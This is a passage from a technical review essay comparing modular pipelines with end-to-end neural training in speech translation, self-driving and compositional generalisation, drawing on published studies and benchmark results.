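However, the single network with intermediate labels was probably trained on just as many multiplications. A random sample of 160 problems contains about 80% of the possible pairs of a and b, each labelled with the last digit of its product. But the network received all four digits and had to learn from these examples that c and d do not affect that label. The pipeline's multiplication module received only the two digits to be multiplied, and the pipeline used the same module for both products.

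This may explain why labels were enough for Wies and colleagues but not for Ootani. In the parity task, the labels gave gradient descent a usable signal, and the proof allows the number of examples to grow with the task. Ootani's networks had only 160 examples, so ruling out irrelevant inputs through the pipeline's design mattered much more. The tasks and networks also differed in other ways, so neither result shows how much labels or modules would help a large model.

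The pipeline's high scores also came partly from memorisation. In one run, the pipeline got 97% of problems right when the addition module had seen the pair of numbers before, but only 10% when it had not. In another run the figures were 98% and 99%, so the module in that run had learned to add. Memorising 80 of 100 cases is a reasonable way to solve a task this small, but it would not work for adding eight-digit numbers, where there are 10^16 possible inputs.

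The single network could also learn the task from final answers alone when it had more data. It succeeded in four of ten runs with 2,000 complete problems and in all ten with 3,000.

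## What training the whole system together gains

Given enough examples, Ootani's single network learned the task without anyone dividing it into parts. When data are plentiful, joint training has three advantages over training modules separately: useful information does not have to fit through an interface that a person chose, each part can adapt to the actual errors of the part before it, and later parts can correct what earlier parts learn.

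### What a best guess leaves out

Suppose a caller on a poor phone line says "clé", the French word for "key", also spelled "clef". A speech recogniser gives "blé" (wheat) a probability of 40%, "clé" 35% and "clef" 25%. A pipeline that passes on only the most likely word would translate it as "wheat". A translator that received all three probabilities could add those for "clé" and "clef", giving "key" 60%, and choose correctly.

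The probability of a translation y for a recording a is the sum of p(t | a) · p(y | t) over every possible transcript t. The pipeline keeps only the term for the most likely transcript, so its answer can be wrong even if the recogniser's probabilities are accurate and the translator makes no mistakes.

The interface causes this loss, rather than separate training, so developers can reduce it by passing on several candidates with their probabilities. This gets harder with longer inputs, since a sentence with 20 doubtful words, each with two plausible versions, has about a million possible transcripts. A list of transcripts also can't restore information that none of them contains, such as the speaker's tone of voice.

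*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines the loss at the transcript as I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), the information that the audio A gives about the right answer Y minus the information that the transcript T gives. Suppose people say "bravo" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half, and their tone always shows which. The audio gives one bit of information about whether the speaker is sincere and the transcript gives none, so the loss is one bit. The loss is never negative, because the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio.

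However, a system with access to more information may not use it. Billa tested four language models that take audio directly, along with pipelines that combine the speech recogniser Whisper with a text-only language model. In recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the best pipeline got 51.8% right. Three audio models got between 30.2% and 43.6%, and the fourth, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 51.9%. Gemini was clearly better at detecting sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%, but Google has not published its size or training data, so the lead may not come from the audio.

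One of the audio models, Ultravox, behaved much like a pipeline. Billa had it and a pipeline built on the same language model sort news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of those cases the pipeline's transcription was correct. Ultravox has no transcript at its boundary, but its training seems to have produced something similar inside the model.

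### Adapting to the errors of the previous part

A translator trained separately usually learns from clean text, but must then translate a recogniser's output, mistakes included. Suppose someone says "J'ai perdu ma clé" (I have lost my key) and the recogniser writes "ma blé". Because "blé" is masculine, "ma blé" never appears in correct French, so a translator trained only on correct text can't learn what it stands for. If the two parts are trained together, the translator can learn that this recogniser writes "ma blé" when people say "ma clé".

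Developers can get some of this benefit without joint training by adding errors to the translator's training text. According to *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, earlier work found that this helps only to the extent that the added errors resemble real ones. Most of the wrong words in the Vietnamese transcripts came from systematic confusions between similar sounds, so replacing words at random would prepare the translator poorly. The simplest way to get realistic errors is to run the recogniser on recordings and train the translator on the resulting transcripts.

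Either way, the translator becomes less modular. It was supposed to translate French text, but it has now learned to translate one recogniser's output. If the developers replace the recogniser with a better one, the translator may need retraining, even though its input is still French text.

### How later layers correct earlier ones

Adapting to errors changes the later part of a system. Joint training can also improve the earlier part.

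Suppose the right answer for an input x is x + 0.1x³, where x follows a standard normal distribution. The first part of a system computes s·x and the second adds c·x³, so the ideal settings are s = 1 and c = 0.1. If a developer trains the first part alone, the best value of s is 1.3, because a steeper line captures some of the cubic term. With s frozen at 1.3, the best value of c is only 0.04, and the average squared error is 0.036.

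If the developer retrains the first part, s falls to 1.18, because the second part already accounts for some of the curve. The best c then rises to 0.064, which lowers the best s to 1.108. With further rounds, s converges to 1 and c to 0.1, where the error is 0. Gradient descent on both numbers at once reaches the same point.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Backward Feature Correction* that training all the layers together is essential to how deep networks learn. Layers trained one at a time overfit to patterns that later layers should explain. In joint training, the later layers gradually account for these complicated patterns, which removes the patterns from the error that the earlier layers are trained to reduce.

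In a real network the damage can spread, because later layers build on the features of earlier ones. One of their examples is the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The efficient way to learn the function is to learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ first and reuse it to build the squared term. But training an early layer alone pushes it toward the best approximation to the whole function that it can represent, which could be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. This mixes x₃ into a feature that should not contain it. If the developer then freezes the layer, the next one has to build the squared term from the wrong feature.

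Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier paper on a three-layer network, *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), makes a related point. The target is F(x) + α·G(F(x)), a simple function F plus a small correction that depends on F. A first layer trained alone may learn F with an error of about α. The second layer may then be unable to repair the error, because it receives only the inaccurate version of F.

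The 2020 paper proves that joint training can fix such errors for a particular family of functions. Each function is a stack of layers that square their inputs, with each layer contributing less to the output than the one before. After the first few layers have trained, the squared error in their features is roughly proportional to the square of the next layer's contribution. If three layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01, training the first alone leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in its features. Training the first two together reduces that to about 0.0001, ignoring constants and any error left by the training itself.

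Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of gradient descent learns these functions efficiently, provided the number of layers grows only extremely slowly with the number of inputs. They say they know of no method that does this by training one layer at a time, but they do not prove that such training must fail.

Their experiments on image classifiers are closer to practice. In one, they trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image network, for 80 passes through the data. The layer learned some useful features, which then stopped improving. When they trained all the layers for another 120 passes, the first layer's features began to improve again.

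They also compared layerwise with joint training on two deeper designs, VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, after adjusting the architectures to suit layerwise training. Layerwise training was already less accurate than joint training at the second hidden layer. In moderately wide networks, adding layers beyond the third did not improve its accuracy on test images, while jointly trained networks kept getting more accurate with more layers.

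### A theory of backward coupling

*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benefit of feedback from later layers. The feedback can reveal features that an earlier layer could not have found at all without it.

Suppose a, b and c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = a + abc. A layerwise method might select inputs, or pairs of inputs, that correlate with the label. It would select a, because the average of y·a is 1, but it could drop b and c, because neither they nor any pair of inputs correlates with the label. When the layers are trained together, a later layer that responds to a can send back a modified label, y·a, which equals 1 + bc. The pair bc correlates with this label, so the earlier layer can now find it.

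Dandi and colleagues propose a similar method. It first builds a network layer by layer from the input up, then goes back down from the top. At each boundary it weights the labels by how sensitive the output is to the layer above, looks for features that correlate with the weighted labels and adds them to the layer below. They prove that for one family of functions this recovers features that the forward pass cannot detect.

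They derived the method from the equations of ordinary gradient descent. They also proved that joint training of two neighbouring layers behaves this way near the start, when the weights are very small and the rest of the network is fixed. Later in training, the method is only an approximation. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, adding the backward pass made networks of the same width more accurate. This experiment compared two versions of their method, so it does not show how close either comes to ordinary end-to-end training.

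### Training layers separately with better targets

Layerwise training does much better when each layer gets a better target. In 2019, Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG network in stages to the same accuracy on ImageNet as end-to-end training. While each layer trained, they attached a small temporary network to it that predicted the label. The layer therefore had to produce features that several further layers could use, rather than features that were immediately useful. Allen-Zhu and Li do not count this as layerwise training, because the temporary network can correct the layer beneath it.

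Yulin Wang and colleagues found another cause of the gap in 2021. A block of layers trained to predict the label tends to discard information that doesn't help it immediately but that later blocks could have used. Their remedy, InfoPro, also trains each block to keep enough information to reconstruct the input. It came close to end-to-end accuracy with less than 40% of the memory, because it did not have to store every layer's values at once.

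DiffusionBlocks, which Makoto Shing and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains each block on a task that doesn't depend on the other blocks. The developer adds noise to the correct output, and each block learns to remove the noise within its own range of noise levels. Shing and colleagues report that this matched end-to-end training on several kinds of transformer, including ones that generate text. If this holds for much larger models, separate training could become a practical way to save memory. It would not necessarily make the models easier to check, because the only specification anyone has for a partly denoised answer is that it should be closer to the right one.

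### Pipelines and end-to-end systems in speech translation

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly contest in which research groups submit translation systems. According to *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), every entry to the 2024 offline track, where systems receive the whole recording before translating, was a pipeline. This shows that the entrants expected pipelines to work best, but without end-to-end entries, the results can't be used to compare the two designs.

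The 2025 IWSLT contest drew 32 teams (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*, 2025). In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026), one group says it is entering a pipeline again partly because pipelines performed best in 2025. It also values being able to choose each component separately.

In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison, testing 22 systems with fewer than 32 billion parameters on 16 benchmarks. Twelve were pipelines that joined a speech recogniser to a language model. Six were SpeechLLMs, which are language models that take audio directly, and four were speech models without a large language model. The tests covered translation in both directions between English and German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and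 from English into Dutch.

Papi and colleagues concluded that pipelines were the most reliable overall, but that the best SpeechLLMs matched or beat them in several settings. The speech models without a language model usually did worse than both. For example, Meta's Seamless scored 77.1 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure when it translated European Parliament speeches from English. When the language model Aya translated Seamless's transcripts instead, the score was 91.0. According to earlier research that Papi and colleagues cite, when two systems differ by two points on this measure, people agree with it about which is better about 90% of the time.

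Most of these comparisons mix the effects of architecture with those of different language models and training data. In a better-controlled one, Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, a SpeechLLM from Alibaba, with four pipelines that used the text model Qwen3.

| Test and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best of the four pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
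| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| Online videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni beat the Whisper pipeline on every test. It also beat the best pipeline for each test on five of the seven, always by less than two points. The last column overstates how well a pipeline would do in practice, because a developer would have to know in advance which recogniser suits each kind of recording. But Qwen3-Omni had extra training to connect speech with the language model, while the pipelines used their components unchanged. The results suggest that joint training helps somewhat when the language model is similar, but they do not isolate its effect.

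Human judges rated a smaller sample of 60 items for each of eight language pairs. The pipeline averaged 81.7, the SpeechLLM 80.4 and the speech model 78.3. The order varied between languages, and the SpeechLLM left out content ten times, compared with six for the pipeline.

Given the three mechanisms, end-to-end systems should do best where transcripts lose information or contain many errors. The evidence is mixed. Papi and colleagues found that nearly all the SpeechLLMs held up at least as well as the pipelines on noisy recordings. The pipelines' recognisers often invented text, and their language models, which had no access to the audio, repeated or amplified the mistakes. But on emotional speech, where tone should matter most, pipelines did better than every SpeechLLM except Qwen3-Omni.

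Billa found the opposite for noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, the strongest pipeline lost at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on the tasks where a transcript should be enough. In judging whether a film review was positive, it lost 2.6 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2. Billa used synthetic voices and tasks with only a few possible answers. A garbled transcript may do less harm in such tasks than in translation, since a reader can often tell from a few words that a review is positive.

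Data and model size matter at least as much in comparisons for less common languages:

- For Telugu, *TeluguST-46* (2025) found that the best pipeline scored 23.99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the best end-to-end model 17.1. But the pipeline's recogniser had learned from over 800 hours of speech, while the end-to-end model had less than 100 hours of translated speech for fine-tuning.
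- For Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found a consistent advantage for end-to-end models and audio language models over pipelines, whose recognisers passed on errors. One of the audio models was Google's Gemini 3.1, which is probably much larger than the translation models in the pipelines.

The Telugu case shows the main practical advantage of a pipeline, which is that it can make full use of both transcribed speech and translated text. There is a great deal of each, but recordings with translations are much rarer.

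Some systems now combine the two approaches. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared four systems that produce spoken translations. Qwen3-Omni had the best written translation into English, but a two-stage pipeline led when the benchmark scored a transcript of the spoken output. The pipeline's first stage was Voxtral, a SpeechLLM that merges recognition and translation by going straight from speech to translated text. Only the step from text to voice was separate.

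### What driving companies mean by "end-to-end"

A traditional self-driving system is a pipeline in which one module detects and tracks road users, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. Companies now use "end-to-end" for several alternatives to this design.

Tesla trains a network end to end, from camera images to driving commands. In a talk in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that training adjusts the whole network, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. He argued that a modular system can lose information at the interface between perception and planning. A car should wait for chickens crossing the road but go around geese standing in it, and a list of objects with positions and speeds may not contain what the planner needs to tell the two situations apart. Elluswamy also said that the network can produce a three-dimensional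 picture of its surroundings and explanations in words, which help engineers find faults.

Wayve, a British company, also trains a single model to turn sensor data into a driving plan, and says the model needs no detailed map prepared in advance. In a 2019 paper, its researchers first trained the image-processing part of the network to label objects, estimate distances and track motion. They then trained a driving policy that received the network's internal values rather than a list of objects. The system therefore had intermediate supervision as well as driving commands to learn from, but no fixed interface between its parts.

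In December 2025, Waymo described a mixed design whose components exchange learned vectors and can all be trained together. The system also produces explicit objects, their properties and a map of the road. According to Waymo, engineers use these structured outputs for simulation, evaluation and training, and a separate layer on the car checks each planned path before the car follows it. The company says this design is better than either a pure pipeline or a pure end-to-end system, but it has not published a comparison that would let outsiders test the claim.

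Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues against relying on one network. Its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, led the parity experiments on failures of gradient descent. In 2024, he and Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, wrote that a network trained to imitate people learns common behaviour rather than correct behaviour. Many drivers roll through stop signs, for example, and few show how to handle a rare emergency. Mobileye therefore combines several learned components with explicit rules for safe distances. For decisions such as where the lane goes, it uses a primary system, a "guardian" that checks the primary's answer, and a fallback for when that answer fails the check. As with backup sensors, this helps only if the components do not fail together.

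In January 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced a similar arrangement for a Mercedes-Benz car. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a conventional software system runs alongside it as a safeguard.

### The evidence from driving

Waymo has the strongest published crash data. A 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo employees did the analysis, although much of the underlying crash data is public. The study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than comparing architectures, and its data end in January 2025, before the company described its current design.

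Tesla publishes figures on miles between crashes, but a human driver supervised most of those miles, and the groups it compares differ in the cars they drive and the roads they use. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the driving system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Neither company's record can show whether end-to-end training is safer, because Waymo uses laser sensors, radar and detailed maps in selected cities, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and operates over a much wider area.

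Academic benchmarks allow closer comparisons. UniAD, a 2023 network by Yihan Hu and colleagues, trains object tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together, with labels for each. Its planned paths led to fewer collisions when the network included the intermediate tasks than when it trained on planning alone. But the benchmark compared those paths with recorded drives, without the network controlling a car. Other researchers later found that a system could score well on the benchmark using little more than the car's own speed and recent motion.

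Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that Alpamayo-R1, a model that writes a short explanation of the situation before choosing a path, planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicted only the path. The same year, Poutine, a model with three billion parameters, won Waymo's contest for end-to-end driving from camera images. On validation data, an early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on a measure based on human raters' preferences, and the human driver's actual path scored 8.13. The contest was only for end-to-end systems, so it did not compare them with pipelines.

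These benchmark results support training the parts together and keeping labels for intermediate tasks. They give little reason to remove the intermediate outputs altogether.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument against hand-designed structure in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. In chess, large-scale search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge helps at first but later limits progress and makes researchers reluctant to change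 course. Elluswamy cited the same lesson in favour of Tesla's design.

Sutton noted in 2019 that the best image-recognition networks still had convolution built in. In 2020, Google researchers tested a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when both were first trained on 300 million. Built-in structure substituted for data, as it did in Ootani's pipeline, and became less useful as data increased.

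Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people still supply much of the structure in successful systems. Convolution is a human design, and people choose the architecture, the training data and the task. Brooks added that relying on ever more computation has drawbacks, including energy use. His reply weakens the claim that learning can do without human design, but it does not show which designs will last.

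The lesson also applies less directly to pipelines than it may seem, because both halves of a modern speech pipeline are general learning systems trained on enormous amounts of data. The only hand-designed part is the text between them, and using text gives them access to that much data. Sutton's argument implies that end-to-end systems will overtake pipelines as more translated speech becomes available, and the results for Qwen3-Omni are consistent with that.

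In driving, too, a module can benefit from scale. Waymo researchers trained a network on up to 500,000 hours of driving data and reported in 2025 that prediction and planning errors fell steadily as they used more computation. The network received descriptions of road users and the road, not camera images, so it was one learned module in a larger system.

Developers can also let training determine a system's internal structure and keep human-readable outputs only at a few boundaries, as Waymo describes. The lesson concerns performance, whereas a main reason for keeping these outputs is that they can be checked. A list of pedestrians and their positions lets a separate program test whether a planned path would hit any of them, even if the planner uses much richer information. As with runtime monitors, though, the check is weaker if the same network produces both the list and the path.

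## Generalising to new combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a driving system trained on cyclists by day and lorries at night may encounter a cyclist at night. In a standard test, a model trains on red squares and blue circles and then has to handle a red circle. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes compositional generalisation from handling a new number or arrangement of objects, such as going from two stacked blocks to three.

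### Counting combinations

Suppose a shop sells a computer made of ten parts, with ten options for each part. There are 10^10 possible computers. If the price is just the sum of the parts' prices, 91 quotes are enough to work out all of them: one for a standard computer, and one for each of the 90 computers that differ from it in a single part. In the same way, a system of ten modules with ten options each could in principle learn to handle 10^10 combinations from very few examples. This works only under four conditions:

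- Every option appears in training. Nobody can work out the price of a screen that no quote includes.
- The same rule combines the options in every case. If the shop discounts one particular pair of options, the 91 quotes may not reveal it. Allowing a separate effect for every pair raises the number of quotes to 3,736, and allowing an unrelated price for every computer raises it to 10^10.
- The training combinations overlap. If a red square is worth 5 points and a blue circle 3, a red circle could be worth anything. If a blue square is worth 4, and points for colour and shape simply add up, a red circle must be worth 5 + 3 − 4 = 4.
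- The learner finds this rule and not another one that fits the same training data.

A modular architecture can help the learner find the rule, but it cannot supply missing options or missing overlap. Modules that run in sequence must also handle whatever earlier modules pass them. Ivanov and colleagues proved that their modules do this for the segments of their racing track, but learned modules usually have no such guarantee.

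### Building a network for each question

Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, apply this idea to questions about images. The system assembles a new network for each question from a shared stock of modules. For "Is there an A left of a B?", it might use one module for "A", one for "B" and one for "left of". It also needs a layout to set how the modules connect. In a tree, the A and B modules both read the image and pass their results to the "left of" module. In a chain, the A module reads the image and passes its result to the B module, which passes its own result to the "left of" module.

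*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) compared these layouts on images of five letters or digits. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) allow 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions about two different characters. In the hardest version, training paired each first character with only one second character, so the networks trained on 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896. Every version had about a million training examples, so the easier ones had more varied questions but not more data.

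The tree answered nearly all the new questions correctly. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training covered every question. Both had three modules controlled by the same words. The tree probably did better because its "left of" module can compare two positions without information about which characters are there. In the chain, the B module's input already depends on the first character, so a new pair can give it an input unlike any in training.

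Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, got 13.7% and 34.7% of the new questions wrong, but MAC's error rate was only about 0.5% in three of 15 runs. In those runs, separate units had learned to focus on each of the two characters, so training sometimes divided the work in a similar way without a fixed layout.

Bahdanau and colleagues then replaced some of the designer's decisions with choices learned in training. The table shows error rates on new questions for one of their two types of module.

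| What training had to choose | One partner per character | 18 partners per character |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or chain, starting at 10% tree | 47.5% | 5.1% |
| Tree or chain, starting at 50% tree | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Tree or chain, starting at 90% tree | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Which words control each module, in a fixed tree | 27.2% | 0.2% |

Even a 10% starting probability is generous, because a realistic task would have far more than two possible layouts. But more varied data helped a great deal. With just two partners per character, nine of the ten runs that learned the word assignments were almost perfect.

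*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also found module networks ahead of MAC and FiLM on this test. It adds that the comparison is not direct, because the module networks receive the best layout for each question. Part of their advantage is therefore extra information about the task.

### Given and learned assignments

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much that information is worth. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each example contains two numbers and a label c that names a rule, and the answer is α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂. One rule might be 2x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − 3x₂. They compared four designs:

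- a single network
- a modular network that learns from the whole input how much to use each module
- a modular network that learns this from the rule label alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The network with given assignments did best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest with many rules. The network that learned its assignments from the whole input beat the single network only narrowly. Its modules tended to "collapse", with some never used and others covering several rules. The collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialised modules would have helped most. Choosing modules from the rule label alone reduced the collapse but did not eliminate it.

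These models had unlimited training data, so a shortage of examples does not explain the collapse. But Mittal and colleagues did not tune the settings for each design, and their tests outside the training range used larger inputs or sequences of different lengths, not specifically new combinations of rules. The study is therefore better evidence about whether modules learn distinct jobs than about compositional generalisation. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in its theory, where a designer can guarantee a compositional architecture but not that its modules will specialise.

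### When examples determine the modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when a learner can recover hidden modules from examples. In their set-up, a "teacher" network creates each task by adding up weight matrices:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Each matrix Θ is a module, and each number z sets how much of that module the task uses. Most z are 0. A "student" network with the same design is trained only on inputs and answers, so it must learn both the modules and the mixture for each task.

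They proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly also fits every other mixture, given some technical assumptions and three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules. With six modules, training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 does not prepare the student for the pair 1–6. Adding the pair 3–4 does.
- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

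Connection matters because units in a network can swap places. Suppose modules A and B each give two units the weights 1 and −1, and the output is the sum of the units. Each module alone computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. When both are used, their weights add to 2 and −2, and the output is 2|x|. A student that learned B with the units swapped, as −1 and 1, would still solve every task that uses B alone. But adding this version to A gives weights 0 and 0, so the student would always output 0. A training task that used both modules would have exposed the mistake.

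If training covers a chain of overlapping pairs of modules, the theorem needs only three random tasks per pair. For 30 modules, that is 29 × 3 = 87 tasks, even though there are over a billion ways to choose which modules to use. However, the proof assumes unlimited examples of each task and does not show that gradient descent will find a perfect fit.

In experiments with limited data, modular students did well on new combinations, while two monolithic designs, ANIL and MAML, did not. The modular students did worse when a task combined more modules than any training task had, and when the students had many more modules or units than the teacher. For example, a student with one module for every training task can fit each task separately without learning what the tasks share.

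### How many examples a learner needs

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, compared how much data the two designs need as the number of inputs, m, grows. They assume that the right answer is a sum of k functions:

y(x) = (y₁(U₁ᵀx) + … + y_k(U_kᵀx)) / √k

Each Uᵀx is a short list of b numbers computed from the m inputs, so each function depends on only a few quantities.

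In their model, a monolithic network with p parameters leaves a share (p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m) of the target's variation unrepresented, where Ω is a constant above 1. If Ω is 2 and p is 9,999, this share is 10% for two inputs but 99% for ten. For a modular network with p parameters in each module, b replaces m in the formula, so if b is 2, the share stays at 10% however many inputs there are. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples required grows exponentially with m for a monolithic network but does not depend on m for a modular one.

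This analysis treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which probably hides much of the difficulty of finding the right inputs for each module. On a task built from sine waves, an ordinary modular network needed more examples than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training that searches for the module inputs that let the model fit the data with the smallest weights. With this step, the modular network beat both the ordinary modular network and the monolithic one. It could also classify several small photographs at once when their classes appeared in combinations that were not in the training data. The number of examples it needed still grew with m, which they attribute to the difficulty of training.

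When the designer already knows which inputs belong together, ordinary training can be enough for generalisation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) used targets of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)], such as the bell-shaped function exp(−x₁² − x₂²). A network with a separate channel for each input learned the correct quadratic function in each channel and gave good answers far outside its training range.

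### What structured inputs do not guarantee

Another approach is to give an ordinary model inputs that already separate the parts, such as one signal for colour and another for shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed this for kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and train only the final weights. Very wide neural networks can behave almost the same way.

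For an input with two parts, z₁ and z₂, such a model's output on a training combination has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model memorise any training data, but a new pair has no such term, so the output is only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). The model can therefore generalise only if the right answers are sums of one value per part.

That rules out some simple tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one group and C and D to another, and the model must output 1 for two items from the same group and 0 otherwise. If the pairs (A, B), (C, D), (A, D) and (C, B) are all new, the model's outputs for the first two must have the same total as its outputs for the last two, because both totals contain the same four values. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so the model can't get all four pairs right.

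Even where sums are the right answer, the model can get them wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld had it add two symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4, training only on pairs with at least one 0. Each new answer is then the true sum multiplied by

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of symbols that training pairs with every other symbol (here just one), and S measures how strongly the features represent single symbols rather than pairs. With S = 0.4, the factor is 2/3, so the model's answer to 2 + 4 is 4. It has attributed part of each training answer to the pair as a whole, and that part is missing for a new pair. With three such symbols, the factor rises to 0.86.

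Convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, trained on pictures instead of symbols, also gave answers too close to 0. Training on a wider range of pairs reduced the error. In another task, a context signal determined which of two pictures mattered. When the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, the networks relied on it and did worse than chance on new combinations.

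The theory does not cover networks that learn substantially new features. Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that other ways of learning could overcome these limits.

### Ordinary networks with more data and better coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks can generalise to new combinations without built-in modules. They used teachers like those of Schug and colleagues, but the learner was a plain fully connected network that received each input along with a description of the task. On tasks that each combined up to three of 16 modules, it reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 on new combinations, where 1 means perfect prediction, whether the description was a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples.

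Larger networks generalised better when they had enough data, even though they could also memorise more. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The failures of ANIL and MAML therefore do not show that all monolithic networks are unable to generalise to new combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network can approximate any teacher of this kind to within an error of ε using a number of units at most proportional to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules. Doubling M at most doubles this bound, while it multiplies the number of three-module combinations by about eight. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but it is not known whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

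Coverage mattered as much here as it did for modular students. The networks generalised poorly when a module never appeared in training, or when modules appeared only in separate groups. Having a few rare modules also hurt generalisation, but having a few very common ones did not. Redhardt and colleagues showed that any learner needs connected groups, because without them two different teachers can match on every training task but differ on new ones. For example, it is impossible to tell the two versions of module B above apart using the training data, whatever the architecture.

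These results come from synthetic tasks, where researchers know exactly which modules exist. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a greater variety of concepts and combinations helped with images, while more data alone was not enough. An earlier study of questions to a database, *-CFQ* (2020), found that larger training sets kept reducing errors but that new combinations remained difficult at every size tested.

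### Tests from 2026

Recent tests of image, language and robot models give mixed results:

- *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) trained image generators while withholding more and more combinations. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell, especially for spatial relations, and more data helped only a little. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, but withholding combinations also reduces coverage, so the data may be partly responsible.
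- *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) found that the CLIP and SigLIP families, which match images with text, represent different concepts in nearly independent directions. Models that did this more clearly also tended to handle new combinations better.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained language models on basic skills with data structures. This gave little help on harder tasks that also required new skills, and only modest gains when the familiar tasks appeared in everyday language.
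- *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites evidence that robot models that turn images and instructions into movements can struggle to combine skills they have already learned. Its remedy uses existing demonstrations to supervise the individual skills during fine-tuning, a form of sub-task label.

The language result is only partly about recombination, since nobody would expect a model to combine a skill it has never learned with others.

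High scores can be misleading too. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested sequences of modules and found that the choice of training and test sets could greatly change the results, whatever the architecture. One factor is whether different sequences give the same result. For example, adding 1 to every number in a list and then reversing the list is equivalent to reversing it first. A model that has learned one order may therefore pass a test on the other without combining anything in a new way. The paper concludes that many positive results for models that answer directly may come from the design of the benchmark.

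### Separating architecture from data

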